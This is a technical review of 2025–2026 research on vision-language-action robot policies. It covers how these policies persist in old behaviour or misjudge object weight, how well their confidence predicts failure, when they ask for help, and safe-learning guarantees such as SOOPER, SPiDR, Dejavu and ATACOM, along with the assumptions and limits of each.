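In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (August 2026), Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model (the paper is mainly about π0.5) on a simulated task in which the robot puts a named fruit on a plate. They first changed the instruction to name another fruit in the scene, such as peach instead of pear. The robot reached smoothly and competently for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. They then kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object. The robot grasped the named fruit in 3 of 18 episodes, though it may have aimed for it somewhat more often, because the test counts a missed grasp as a failure.

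These percentages come from one task and one fine-tuned policy, so they are weak evidence about robots in general. But a person who gave such a robot a new instruction could not tell from its movements that it was carrying out the old one.

### Lifting a full mug like an empty one

A robot can also find the right object but be wrong about its weight. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, October 2026) tested six models on 23 LIBERO tasks with containers that were much heavier than usual. A full carton of milk weighed 309 grams instead of 32. For closed containers, only the instruction indicated the weight, as in "pick up the full carton of milk". For mugs and bowls, the instruction stayed the same, but the cameras showed coffee or soup inside.

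People lift heavier things more slowly. To test whether the models did too, Xu compared their first ten movement commands after the grasp with those for the original object, then divided the difference by the ordinary variation between runs. A ratio of 1 means that the change in weight had no effect beyond that variation. The ratios for π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA were close to 1.

The other three models changed their movements, but not because of the weight. SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, lifted more slowly whether the instruction mentioned a "full carton of milk", an "empty carton of milk" or just a "carton of milk", so it was reacting to the new wording. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when coffee or soup was visible, whereas a careful person would lift a hot drink more slowly.

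Success fell for every model, but VLA-JEPA lost less than 10 percentage points with either kind of clue. π0-FAST fell from 93% to 74% when the contents were visible. SmolVLA fell from 71% to 12% with the word "full", mostly because of the rewording. For every model, the extra weight lowered success by at most 8 points more than the word "empty" did at the original weight.

Xu also found that the models' internal activity carries some information about an object's weight, though less than about its category or material. The models did not use this information to adjust their lift. LIBERO gives every object the same density, so during fine-tuning a container's weight depended only on its size, and a model could not learn how full and empty containers differ in weight. The demonstrations also show whether a task succeeded, but not how gently each object needed handling.

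### Reading confidence from a policy

False beliefs would be less dangerous if the robot's confidence fell whenever it was about to act on one. A policy is calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

P(success | stated confidence = c) = c.

A well-calibrated model succeeds in 80% of the attempts that it rates 80% likely to succeed. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) measured how far four models are from this ideal.

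These models don't state a confidence, so Zollo and Zemel had to derive one. OpenVLA issues seven commands (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper) and divides the range of each into small intervals. For each command, it gives every interval a probability and carries out the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven chosen intervals. In an invented example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 1.00 give a confidence of 0.87.

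This number measures how strongly the model favors its next movement, not its chance of completing the task. A model that always reaches for the same spot may strongly favor that movement whether or not the bottle is there. Zollo and Zemel therefore test how closely confidence matches success. They sort attempts by confidence into groups of equal size, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and average the gaps. The table shows confidence before the first movement, over 500 simulated attempts per entry.

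| Model | Success, single objects | Average gap (points) | Success, long tasks | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 88% | 6 | 53% | 38 |
| MolmoAct | 94% | 5 | 77% | 18 |
| UniVLA | 96% | 8 | 93% | 13 |
| NORA | 96% | 21 | 67% | 18 |

OpenVLA succeeds on 53% of long tasks, so its gap there would be consistent with an average confidence of about 91%. NORA succeeds on 96% of single-object tasks, so it can be overconfident by at most 4 points on average, and its gap there must come mostly from too little confidence. A high success rate therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration.

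In tests with OpenVLA and UniVLA, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then stopped improving or got worse. Late in a failed attempt, confidence can stay high after an irreversible mistake because the model may still strongly favor one next movement even though the task can no longer be completed. Checking confidence halfway through therefore seems more useful than checking it late. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, OpenVLA's confidence dropped sharply before the gripper touched the bottle, and the gripper later knocked the bottle over. A rule that stopped the robot when confidence was low near an object could have prevented this, but it would also have interrupted an attempt that went on to succeed.

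Zollo and Zemel propose two inexpensive corrections. For one of them, a language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, and the system averages the robot's confidence over all 20 while the robot acts only on the original. This reduced OpenVLA's average gap by up to about 40%. The other is a form of Platt scaling, which replaces a raw confidence c with

1/(1 + e^−(αc + β)),

where α and β come from attempts with known outcomes. With invented values of α = 6 and β = −5, a raw confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.60. Fitting separate values for each of the seven commands worked better than one pair for all of them, in some cases by almost 20%. Neither correction changes the robot's movements, so the robot fails as often as before unless someone acts on the better numbers.

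### Ranking failures is not calibration

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 90% confidence before every attempt, but this doesn't help decide which attempts to stop. For that, its confidence must also be lower before attempts that will fail. AUROC again measures the ranking, in this case how reliably failed attempts get lower confidence than successful ones.

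VLAConf, Huang and colleagues' method, estimates success from how familiar a situation looks. It works with π0.5, whose flow-matching design provides no probabilities for Zollo and Zemel's method to average. The researchers assign a random list of +1s and −1s to every moment in the successful demonstrations, and train a small network to reproduce each list from the frozen model's internal activity. The network can learn the list exactly if a situation occurs only once, but if it occurs n times with n different lists, the best the network can do is output their average, whose entries have an average squared size of about 1/n. A large output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp and a bad sign after one. Platt scaling, fitted on successful and failed attempts, then converts the result into a probability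 of success.

The table compares VLAConf with three alternatives during simulated tasks with π0.5.

| Method | Average gap (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every attempt | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression on the model's internal activity | 5.6 | 0.73 |
| DeepSVDD, another measure of unfamiliarity | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| VLAConf | 6.2 | 0.88 |

The constant guess has the smallest calibration gap but ranks failures no better than chance, while VLAConf has the largest gap and ranks failures best. Either method could look best in a paper that reported only one of these columns, depending on which one it chose.

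Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf on 151 attempts with a physical arm and report that it remains informative. Their numbers give little support for this. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The last column below shows the score from predicting the task's overall success rate for every attempt.

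| Task | Successes | Brier score, VLAConf | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Toy duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant forecast has the advantage of hindsight, but for the towel it is just 50% every time, which requires no knowledge. VLAConf may still have ranked the attempts usefully, but the paper's main physical results don't include an AUROC, which would measure this.

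Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changes the model itself so that its confidence reflects outcomes. The training uses pairs of moments from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, at about the same relative time, and minimises

max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)²,

where c⁺ is the confidence in the successful attempt and c⁻ the confidence in the failed one. The loss reaches zero once c⁺ is at least 0.2 higher. Before this training, OpenVLA's AUROC on long simulated tasks was 0.45, so its confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures. Afterwards, with confidence calculated in the same way, it was 0.73.

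Average task success fell from 58% to 55%. The change that brought the improvement may have caused this drop, but with 100 test situations and three training runs, it could also be due to chance. A simple predictor that read the frozen model's internal activity reached 0.64 without changing the robot's behaviour. CalVLA averaged 0.74 over the three runs with the confidence measure used in its training, but the difference from 0.64 was not statistically conclusive. Godwin tested only ranking, not calibration.

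Monitors can also make the same mistake as the robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues built one that reads task progress from π0.5's internal activity and raises an alarm when progress falls behind schedule. It detected blurred or blocked cameras well, with an AUROC of up to 0.96 for whole episodes. But its progress reading hardly changed when the researchers changed which fruit the instruction named. A robot reaching smoothly for the wrong fruit would probably appear to the monitor to be on schedule.

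### Asking for help

A robot with a useful measure of confidence can ask a person for help before it acts when it is unsure. In 2023, Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, an early system of this kind for robots that get their plans from a language model. According to Zollo and Zemel, it makes these planners ask for help with ambiguous instructions while keeping a statistical guarantee on task completion.

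The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a general statistical method. Suppose an engineer collects 99 example situations in which the right action is known, and records the language model's score for the right action in each. The 90th highest of these scores becomes the threshold. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least that much. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If two mugs on the table both fit the instruction "bring me the mug", two options probably remain, and the robot asks. The right option is among those kept at least 90% of the time, as long as the new situation comes from the same source as the examples.

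That condition fails when the model is confidently wrong, which is the case that matters most here. If a language model has wrongly learned that a certain plastic bowl can go in the oven, it may give this option a high score and every alternative a low one. Only that option then passes the threshold, so the robot puts the bowl in the oven without asking. The method detects ambiguity only when it appears in the model's scores, so it misses confident errors.

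Later systems extend the idea from plans to movements. INSIGHT uses a model's action probabilities, and how they change over time, to predict when the robot should request help. Huang and colleagues point out that this method doesn't directly apply to flow-matching models. In a 2026 system by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, a separate verifier chooses whether to act, ask about the instruction or request help with the movement, depending on what the uncertainty is about.

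Huang and colleagues tested how much expert help improves π0.5's performance in 300 simulated attempts. When VLAConf's confidence fell low enough, an expert policy took over for up to four chunks of actions, then returned control to π0.5.

| What triggered help | Attempts with help | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0% | 88.7% |
| Random choice | 9% | 89.7% |
| Fixed moment in the task | 9% | 91.0% |
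| DeepSVDD | 10% | 93.0% |
| VLAConf | 10% | 94.7% |

VLAConf avoided about half of the failures with help in a tenth of the attempts. However, the researchers chose which attempts would get help by ranking complete recordings of unassisted runs, and a working robot can't do this because it has to decide during the attempt. VLAConf's success rate was 92.0% with help in 30% of attempts, while help at a fixed moment gave a higher rate, 94.0%, with help in only 27%.

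### What practice can correct

Trial and error could correct a robot's false beliefs, because reaching for the wrong fruit would earn no reward. The experiments on missing bottles, exchanged fruit and heavy mugs didn't test this, because they all measured policies trained by imitation. The closest evidence comes from further imitation training. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA and π0.5 to grasp a named object among five on a simulated table, and varied how far the objects could move from their usual places. Each row shows the percentage of 100 test episodes.

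| Model | Where the objects stood | Grasped the named object | Grasped anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Near their usual places | 90% | 98% |
| SmolVLA | In larger areas around those places | 41% | 50% |
| SmolVLA | Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% |
| π0.5 | In larger areas around those places | 10% | 11% |
| π0.5 | Anywhere on the table | 6% | 15% |

SmolVLA did better than π0.5 when the objects stayed in their own areas, but π0.5 was slightly ahead when they could be anywhere on the table. Most failures were smooth, confident grasps at seemingly arbitrary spots. With objects anywhere on the table, increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference to SmolVLA and helped π0.5 slightly.

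In another test, each object appeared in three of five areas during training. SmolVLA grasped the named object in 44% of episodes when it was in one of its three training areas, and in none when it was in one of the other two. The model had seen every object and every area, but not those combinations. It came within 5 centimetres of the named object in only 2% of the episodes with new combinations, so it failed mainly because it reached for the wrong place.

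The demonstrations came from agents that had learned by trial and error and succeeded in 85% to 98% of attempts, so the task can be learned through practice. But those agents received the exact position of every object and practised for 30 million steps. Their success doesn't show that a model working from camera images would lose its false beliefs in an hour on a physical robot.

Practice can correct a belief only if the belief sometimes leads to a different reward. If the pear is always in the same place, a policy that looks for it and one that reaches for its usual spot succeed equally often, so training doesn't favour the better one. If someone moves the pear in 5% of 200 practice attempts, the robot gets ten failures, but it can learn from them only if it explores widely enough. With the narrow exploration of BEE or EXPO-FT, it may never reach a fruit on the other side of the plate unless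 a person guides it there. Practice also strengthens the mistake if the judge of success accepts the wrong fruit.

False beliefs about weight may be harder to correct when the agent is rewarded only for success, because it still gets the reward if it lifts a cup fast and spills only a little coffee.

Practice on a fixed layout might even make the robot's confidence more misleading. Trial and error makes rewarded movements more probable, and confidence measures like Zollo and Zemel's average those probabilities. After hundreds of successful grasps at the same spot, the robot could be very confident even after someone moves the fruit. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning the fruit-picking model through trial and error with the fruit in set positions, then moving the fruit and counting how often the robot still reaches for the old spot.

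## Guarantees that limit reliance on the prior

A robot's confidence is often a poor guide to when it will fail, so engineers also limit what it can do. The recovery policies in earlier experiments reduced failures but came with no proof that harm would stay below a chosen limit. Two other methods have such proofs. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, lets a robot explore only while it can still safely hand control to a cautious prior policy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Dejavu, which tests a simulation-trained policy before it controls the robot. The test uses only data from a policy already known to be safe. Both guarantees hold only if the robot meets the assumptions in the proofs.

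### When the cautious policy takes over

SOOPER uses a learning policy that explores and a cautious prior policy that comes from simulation or recorded data. At each step t, before the robot carries out the learner's proposed action a in situation s, the system calculates

Φ = cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a).

Q is a pessimistic forecast of the safety cost if the robot takes this one action and then follows the prior policy, and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is below the safety budget d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

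Suppose the budget is 1 and the robot has already used 0.3. If the discounted forecast for the next action is 0.6, the total is 0.9, so the robot explores. If the forecast is 0.8, the total is 1.1, so the prior policy takes over. Because the forecast assumes the robot will act cautiously after the next action, the robot can explore places that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior could still bring it back within the budget.

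The forecast comes from a world model that the robot updates with data from every episode. The model consists of several neural networks, and the spread of their predictions, σ, measures how uncertain it is about the next state. Ideally, the forecast would be the highest cost in any world that fits the data, but searching through all of those worlds is impractical. Wendl and colleagues instead add a penalty to the cost of each step:

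cost + kσ,

where k sets the degree of pessimism. They derive a value of k that makes the forecast at least as high as the worst case.

Their first theorem states that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. This holds because the system lets the learner act only after checking that handing over control afterwards would keep the expected total cost below the budget.

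The second theorem states that total regret relative to the best policy that respects the budget grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the world is regular enough to be learned from limited data. As the robot collects data, σ falls, the forecasts become less pessimistic, and the prior policy takes over less often.

The learner practises inside the world model, where it receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, although uncertainty restricts its exploration on the robot. An imagined attempt ends wherever the prior policy would take over, and the learner then receives a conservative estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. This encourages it to find safe behaviour that earns more reward than the prior's. Without these early endings, the measured level of unsafe behaviour stayed high in two simulated tasks.

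### How overconfidence delays the handover

Suppose the networks' average prediction gives a discounted forecast of 0.5, and a realistic penalty for uncertainty adds 0.3. With 0.3 already spent, the total is 1.1, so the prior policy takes over. If the networks agree too closely and the penalty is only 0.1, the total is 0.9, and the robot keeps exploring. By the time the forecast rises, even the prior policy may be unable to prevent an accident. If the handover comes ten steps late, a car that makes 60 decisions per second and drives at 3 metres per second travels an extra half metre.

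The proof rules this out by assuming that the model is strictly calibrated, meaning that, with high probability, the true result of every action in every situation lies within the model's range of plausible outcomes. Many robot policies fail to meet even the far weaker requirement that average confidence match average success.

Networks that learn from the same data can share a mistake. If all their data come from dry floors, they may all predict a firm grip on a wet one, and σ will be small where the robot is about to slip. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, Wendl and colleagues found that a larger k made the robot keep to its budget more reliably without much loss of reward. But a larger k can't help where the networks agree completely, because the penalty is then zero for any k.

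### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues changed the physics between pretraining and practice in five simulated tasks, for example by altering a motor's strength or a pole's length. SOOPER and its competitors started from the same prior policy. SOOPER's cost, averaged over batches of 128 episodes, stayed within the budget throughout training on every task. Its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget.

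In the physical test, a remote-controlled car with a prior policy from a simulator had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the average reward roughly doubled and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues report the mean and standard error of these runs, which don't show whether every run stayed within the budget.

The penalty for hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a crash at twice the speed carried four times the penalty. Just counting collisions instead would have weighted the two crashes equally.

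In a separate simulated navigation task, the prior also made learning faster. The researchers halved the size of the goal after pretraining. Learners that started from random weights didn't learn the task within 200 episodes, even when a pretrained policy could take over, so using the prior only as a fallback would have lost much of its benefit in this task. A pretrained learner with a simple braking rule as its fallback stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

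### Making the simulator pessimistic

SOOPER needs a cautious policy to start from. In the simulated tests with changed physics, that policy came from the method in *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to make a policy safe the first time it runs on a robot.

Ordinary domain randomization averages over many simulated robots, which can hide a dangerously high cost in one of them. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0.2 in each of four simulators and 3.2 in a fifth. The average of 0.8 is within a budget of 1, but if the physical robot behaves like the fifth simulator, the cost is more than three times the budget. The real cost could be higher still if the robot behaves like none of them.

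SPiDR adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the simulators' predictions. If three simulators predict that a robot's speed will be 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second, the variance is 0.04. With a pessimism factor of 5, this adds 0.2 to the cost of that step. In training, the policy has to keep the sum of ordinary costs and penalties within the budget, so it avoids movements whose results are hard to predict.

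The SPiDR paper (As et al.) proves that the resulting policy is safe on the real robot if the penalties are at least as large as the extra safety cost that the simulation-to-reality gap could cause. SPiDR met its safety limits on two physical robot platforms without training on them. However, disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error they all share, and the designer has to choose the pessimism factor without knowing the true gap.

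Too much pessimism is also a problem, because the policy avoids actions that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) criticise worst-case methods such as SPiDR for this. Their method starts cautiously and takes more risk as it identifies the real environment from experience.

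### Testing a policy that has never acted

With Dejavu, a safe policy keeps running the robot while a candidate to replace it trains in simulation. Tangri and Calliess then estimate the candidate's real safety cost from recordings of the current policy. They use importance weighting, which counts each recorded action more or less heavily according to

weight = candidate's probability of the action / current policy's probability of the action.

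In an invented example, a delivery robot can turn a corner fast or slowly. Fast turns have an average cost of 0.5 and slow turns have none. The current policy turns fast 10% of the time, so its average cost is 0.05. The candidate policy would turn fast 20% of the time, so each recorded fast turn gets a weight of 2. The weighted average is 0.10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.10. This equals the candidate's true average cost, 0.20 × 0.5, even though the candidate has never been run on the robot.

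The calculation fails if the candidate takes actions that the current policy never takes, because the recordings don't include the results of those actions. Weights also multiply over an episode. Three actions with a weight of 2 each give a combined weight of 8, so a few unusual recordings can dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore train the candidate to stay close to the current policy and cap the combined weight at about 2.7.

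The recordings give only an estimate of the candidate's cost, so the test also needs an upper bound. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid when the number of episodes is fixed in advance. If engineers check it after every batch and stop at the first good result, the real error rate rises above 5%, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

Dejavu avoids this with a calculation that works like a series of bets. Let Y be the weighted cost of an episode, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be a possible value for its true average. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the average is below m. Each new episode multiplies the capital by

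1 + b(m − Y),

where b is the size of the bet, fixed before the episode. If the true average is m, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A capital of 20 is therefore evidence against m at the 5% level, no matter how often anyone checked along the way.

For example, if m = 0.5, b = 1 and every episode has a cost of 0.2, the capital grows by a factor of 1.3 each time and passes 20 after 12 episodes. The candidate replaces the current policy once the evidence rules out every average cost above the limit.

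### Sharing the allowed error among endless updates

A robot may receive new policies for years. If each test had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, mistakes would become likely after a few dozen updates. Tangri and Calliess instead fix a total for the robot's whole working life and divide it into shares of

1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …

These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow. Their experiments use a total of 7.5%, so the first three shares are 3.75%, 1.25% and 0.625%. They reserve another 2.5% for the chance that the starting policy was unsafe.

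Later shares become tiny, but the amount of data needed grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of 1/α. The hundredth share is about 5,000 times smaller than the first, yet a test at that level needs only about 3.6 times as much data.

Dejavu uses the allowance more efficiently than this schedule. When a candidate passes, its share carries over to the next test. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because if the approved policy is safe, no error has occurred, and if it is unsafe, that run already counts as a failure. When a candidate fails, the researchers can reuse the recordings to test the next one.

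The final theorem bounds the chance that the robot will ever receive a policy whose expected cost is above the limit. The experiments allowed a 10% chance over the whole sequence of updates. The proof requires the candidate policy to train without data from the current policy, so learning takes place in simulation, whereas a robot using SOOPER learns from its own trials.

### What the test costs in data

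Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each. They used a second simulator with different physics in place of the real world, and deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic.

| Task | Cost limit | Average steps of "real" data | Average weight kept after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running without exceeding a speed limit | 5 | 9.57 million | 80% |
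| Reaching goals while avoiding hazards | 8 | 8.65 million | 92% |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 98% |

Dejavu kept the rate of unsafe policies within its allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. HCPI, an older testing method, hardly improved on the starting policy. CPO, which updates the policy directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit.

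SPiDR was also safe. It earned less reward than Dejavu but used no "real" data during training. However, the researchers chose its pessimism factor for each task by trying several values in the stand-in for the real world, and they didn't count the data from those trials.

The last column of the table shows that Dejavu's assumptions didn't fully hold. The proof requires that combined weights never exceed the cap, and if they never did, the average weight would stay at 100%. When the cap removes weight, the test underestimates the candidate's cost. If 20% of the weight were missing at every step of the running task, the paper's formula would allow up to 20 units of hidden cost, four times the limit. That would happen only if the hidden steps had the maximum cost, which is unlikely. Still, the evidence for safety in this task comes more from the separate test episodes than from the theorem.

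The data requirement is high because the test has to allow for rare, heavily weighted episodes. In the running task, a weighted episode could have a cost of up to about 272, while the limit is 5. The average number of episodes needed is at least

2 × ln(1/α) × 267/(limit − candidate's cost).

With an error share of 2%, a candidate with a true cost of 3 needs at least about 1,040 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and one with a true cost of 4 needs at least about 2,090.

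A poor simulator therefore increases the amount of data the test needs without weakening the guarantee. Suppose the simulator predicts a cost of 3. If the real cost is 4, the test needs about twice as much data as it would with an accurate simulator. If the real cost is 5.5, more data will only show more clearly that the candidate is unsafe, and the chance of approving it by mistake stays within its share.

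A robot that makes 50 decisions per second would take about 53 hours to collect the data for the running task. This may be acceptable for a fleet of robots already in use, since the safe policy can collect data while doing its normal work. The proof also assumes that episodes are independent and that the real environment doesn't change, but worn joints or a new floor could make old recordings misleading.

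### Fixed limits on movement

SOOPER, SPiDR and Dejavu all limit an average cost. A safety layer can instead check every movement. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added a layer called ATACOM to two pretrained robot policies, π0 and Octo. Engineers write each limit as a smooth formula g(x) that must stay at or below zero. For a gripper that must remain at least 2 centimetres above a table,

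g = 2 − height.

At a height of 5 centimetres, g is −3, and below 2 centimetres it becomes positive. The layer uses these formulas and a model of the robot to turn each command from the policy into

safe command = drift correction + error correction + B × policy's command.

B reshapes the command so that it can't push the robot past a limit. Close to the table, for example, it can remove the downward part of a movement and keep the forward part. The drift correction accounts for motion that happens without a command, and the error correction brings the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it past a limit. In the tests with π0, the policy issued 15 commands per second and the layer updated 60 times per second.

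Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on more than 300 demonstrations of putting fruit and balls into a box. The arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles without the layer, but every attempt was safe with it. The average success rate was similar, and successful attempts took 25 seconds with the layer instead of 23. On the easiest task, success rose because the gripper no longer lost its alignment by bumping into the table. The researchers located the obstacles with several depth cameras and marked the boxes around them by hand.

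*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier air-hockey test on a physical robot. Octo's violations increased with further imitation training, even though every demonstration was safe. With the safety layer, the robot had no violations.

Other layers use control barrier functions, formulas whose value falls to zero as the robot approaches a hazard. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes them as fast to compute and minimally invasive. Some filters work less well than ATACOM did in these tests. In SafeDojo's comparison, for example, the robot with the AEGIS filter still had some collisions and failed most of its tasks.

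Filtering can hurt performance because a correction may put the robot in a situation that its demonstrations never covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training the policy on more varied demonstrations, so that it can continue after the filter intervenes.

### Which assumptions hold for vision-language-action models

| Method | Main assumptions | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|
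| SOOPER | Safe prior policy, calibrated world model, smooth physics | Expected cost in every episode of learning |
| Dejavu | Safe starting policy, bounded weights, independent episodes | Chance of ever deploying a policy with too high an expected cost |
| SPiDR | Penalties that cover the simulation-to-reality gap | Expected cost from the first use on the robot |
| ATACOM | Accurate robot model, known limits written as formulas | Violations of those limits at each moment |

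Vision-language-action models often don't qualify as a safe starting policy. Fan and colleagues found frequent unsafe behaviour even in highly successful tabletop policies. SOOPER's fallback could instead be a simpler policy, such as one that stops the arm or slowly withdraws it. Stopping is safe for many tabletop arms, but not for a humanoid in mid-stride or a robot pouring boiling water.

**Calibrated uncertainty.** SOOPER has passed a test with camera images, but the task was swinging up a pole, with images of only 64 × 64 pixels. A kitchen contains far more that a world model could get wrong. The proof also assumes that small changes in a movement have small effects, with a known limit on how fast the effects can grow. This assumption suits contact poorly, because a gripper that just touches a glass and one that just misses it can produce very different results.

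**Bounded weights.** Dejavu has to calculate how likely each policy was to choose each recorded action. OpenVLA provides these probabilities, but flow-matching models such as π0.5 don't provide them directly. Long tasks are also difficult because the weights multiply across steps. If the weight were 1.01 at every step, the product over 500 steps would be about 145, far above the cap of 2.7, although weights below 1 at some steps can offset this growth. Dejavu also used millions of steps, hundreds of times more than EXPO-FT needed to fine-tune π0.5.

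Expressing harm as a cost or a formula works for collisions, excessive speed and leaving a work area. ATACOM's assumptions are easiest to meet for a robot arm, because engineers usually know its geometry and joint limits. The layer can also protect against some effects of false beliefs. For example, a robot that reaches for the wrong fruit still won't hit the table, although it will pick up the wrong fruit.

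But engineers can't list every hazard in a home, and many hazards depend on meaning as well as geometry. A box around a cup doesn't show whether the cup holds hot soup or whether a child is about to drink from it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that learned filters remain tied to particular safety requirements, and describes one trained to accept a requirement in words along with the camera image. Tölle and colleagues suggest that language models could write the formulas. With either approach, the guarantee would depend on a language model's knowledge of danger, which is itself a prior that can be wrong.

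### Rare, severe accidents

Even when all the assumptions hold, a limit on expected cost allows occasional disasters. Suppose the budget is 1 and a serious crash has a cost of 100. A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes and otherwise incurs no cost has an expected cost of exactly 1, which is within the budget. SOOPER's guarantee that every episode stays within the budget applies to this expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode can be much higher.

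Discounting can weaken the limit further. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in Dejavu's tests, a crash 300 steps into an episode counts only about 5% as much as a crash at the start. A policy could therefore crash at that point in about 20% of episodes and still meet the limit.

Engineers could assign a higher cost to severe accidents. If the crash in the first example had a cost of 10,000, the budget would permit it in at most one episode in 10,000. But the pessimism factor k in SOOPER's proof grows with the largest possible cost, so the prior policy would take over much earlier. The minimum amount of data Dejavu needs would rise about a hundredfold if the limit and the candidate's margin below it stayed the same.

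Tayal and Nambi also criticise training methods that penalise expected total cost, because these methods often leave some violations. Wendl and colleagues say it is an open problem for SOOPER to guarantee that limits hold with high probability in particular states. A fixed layer can already enforce some limits of this kind, such as a maximum joint angle or a minimum distance from a wall, but only for hazards that engineers have identified in advance and the robot can measure.
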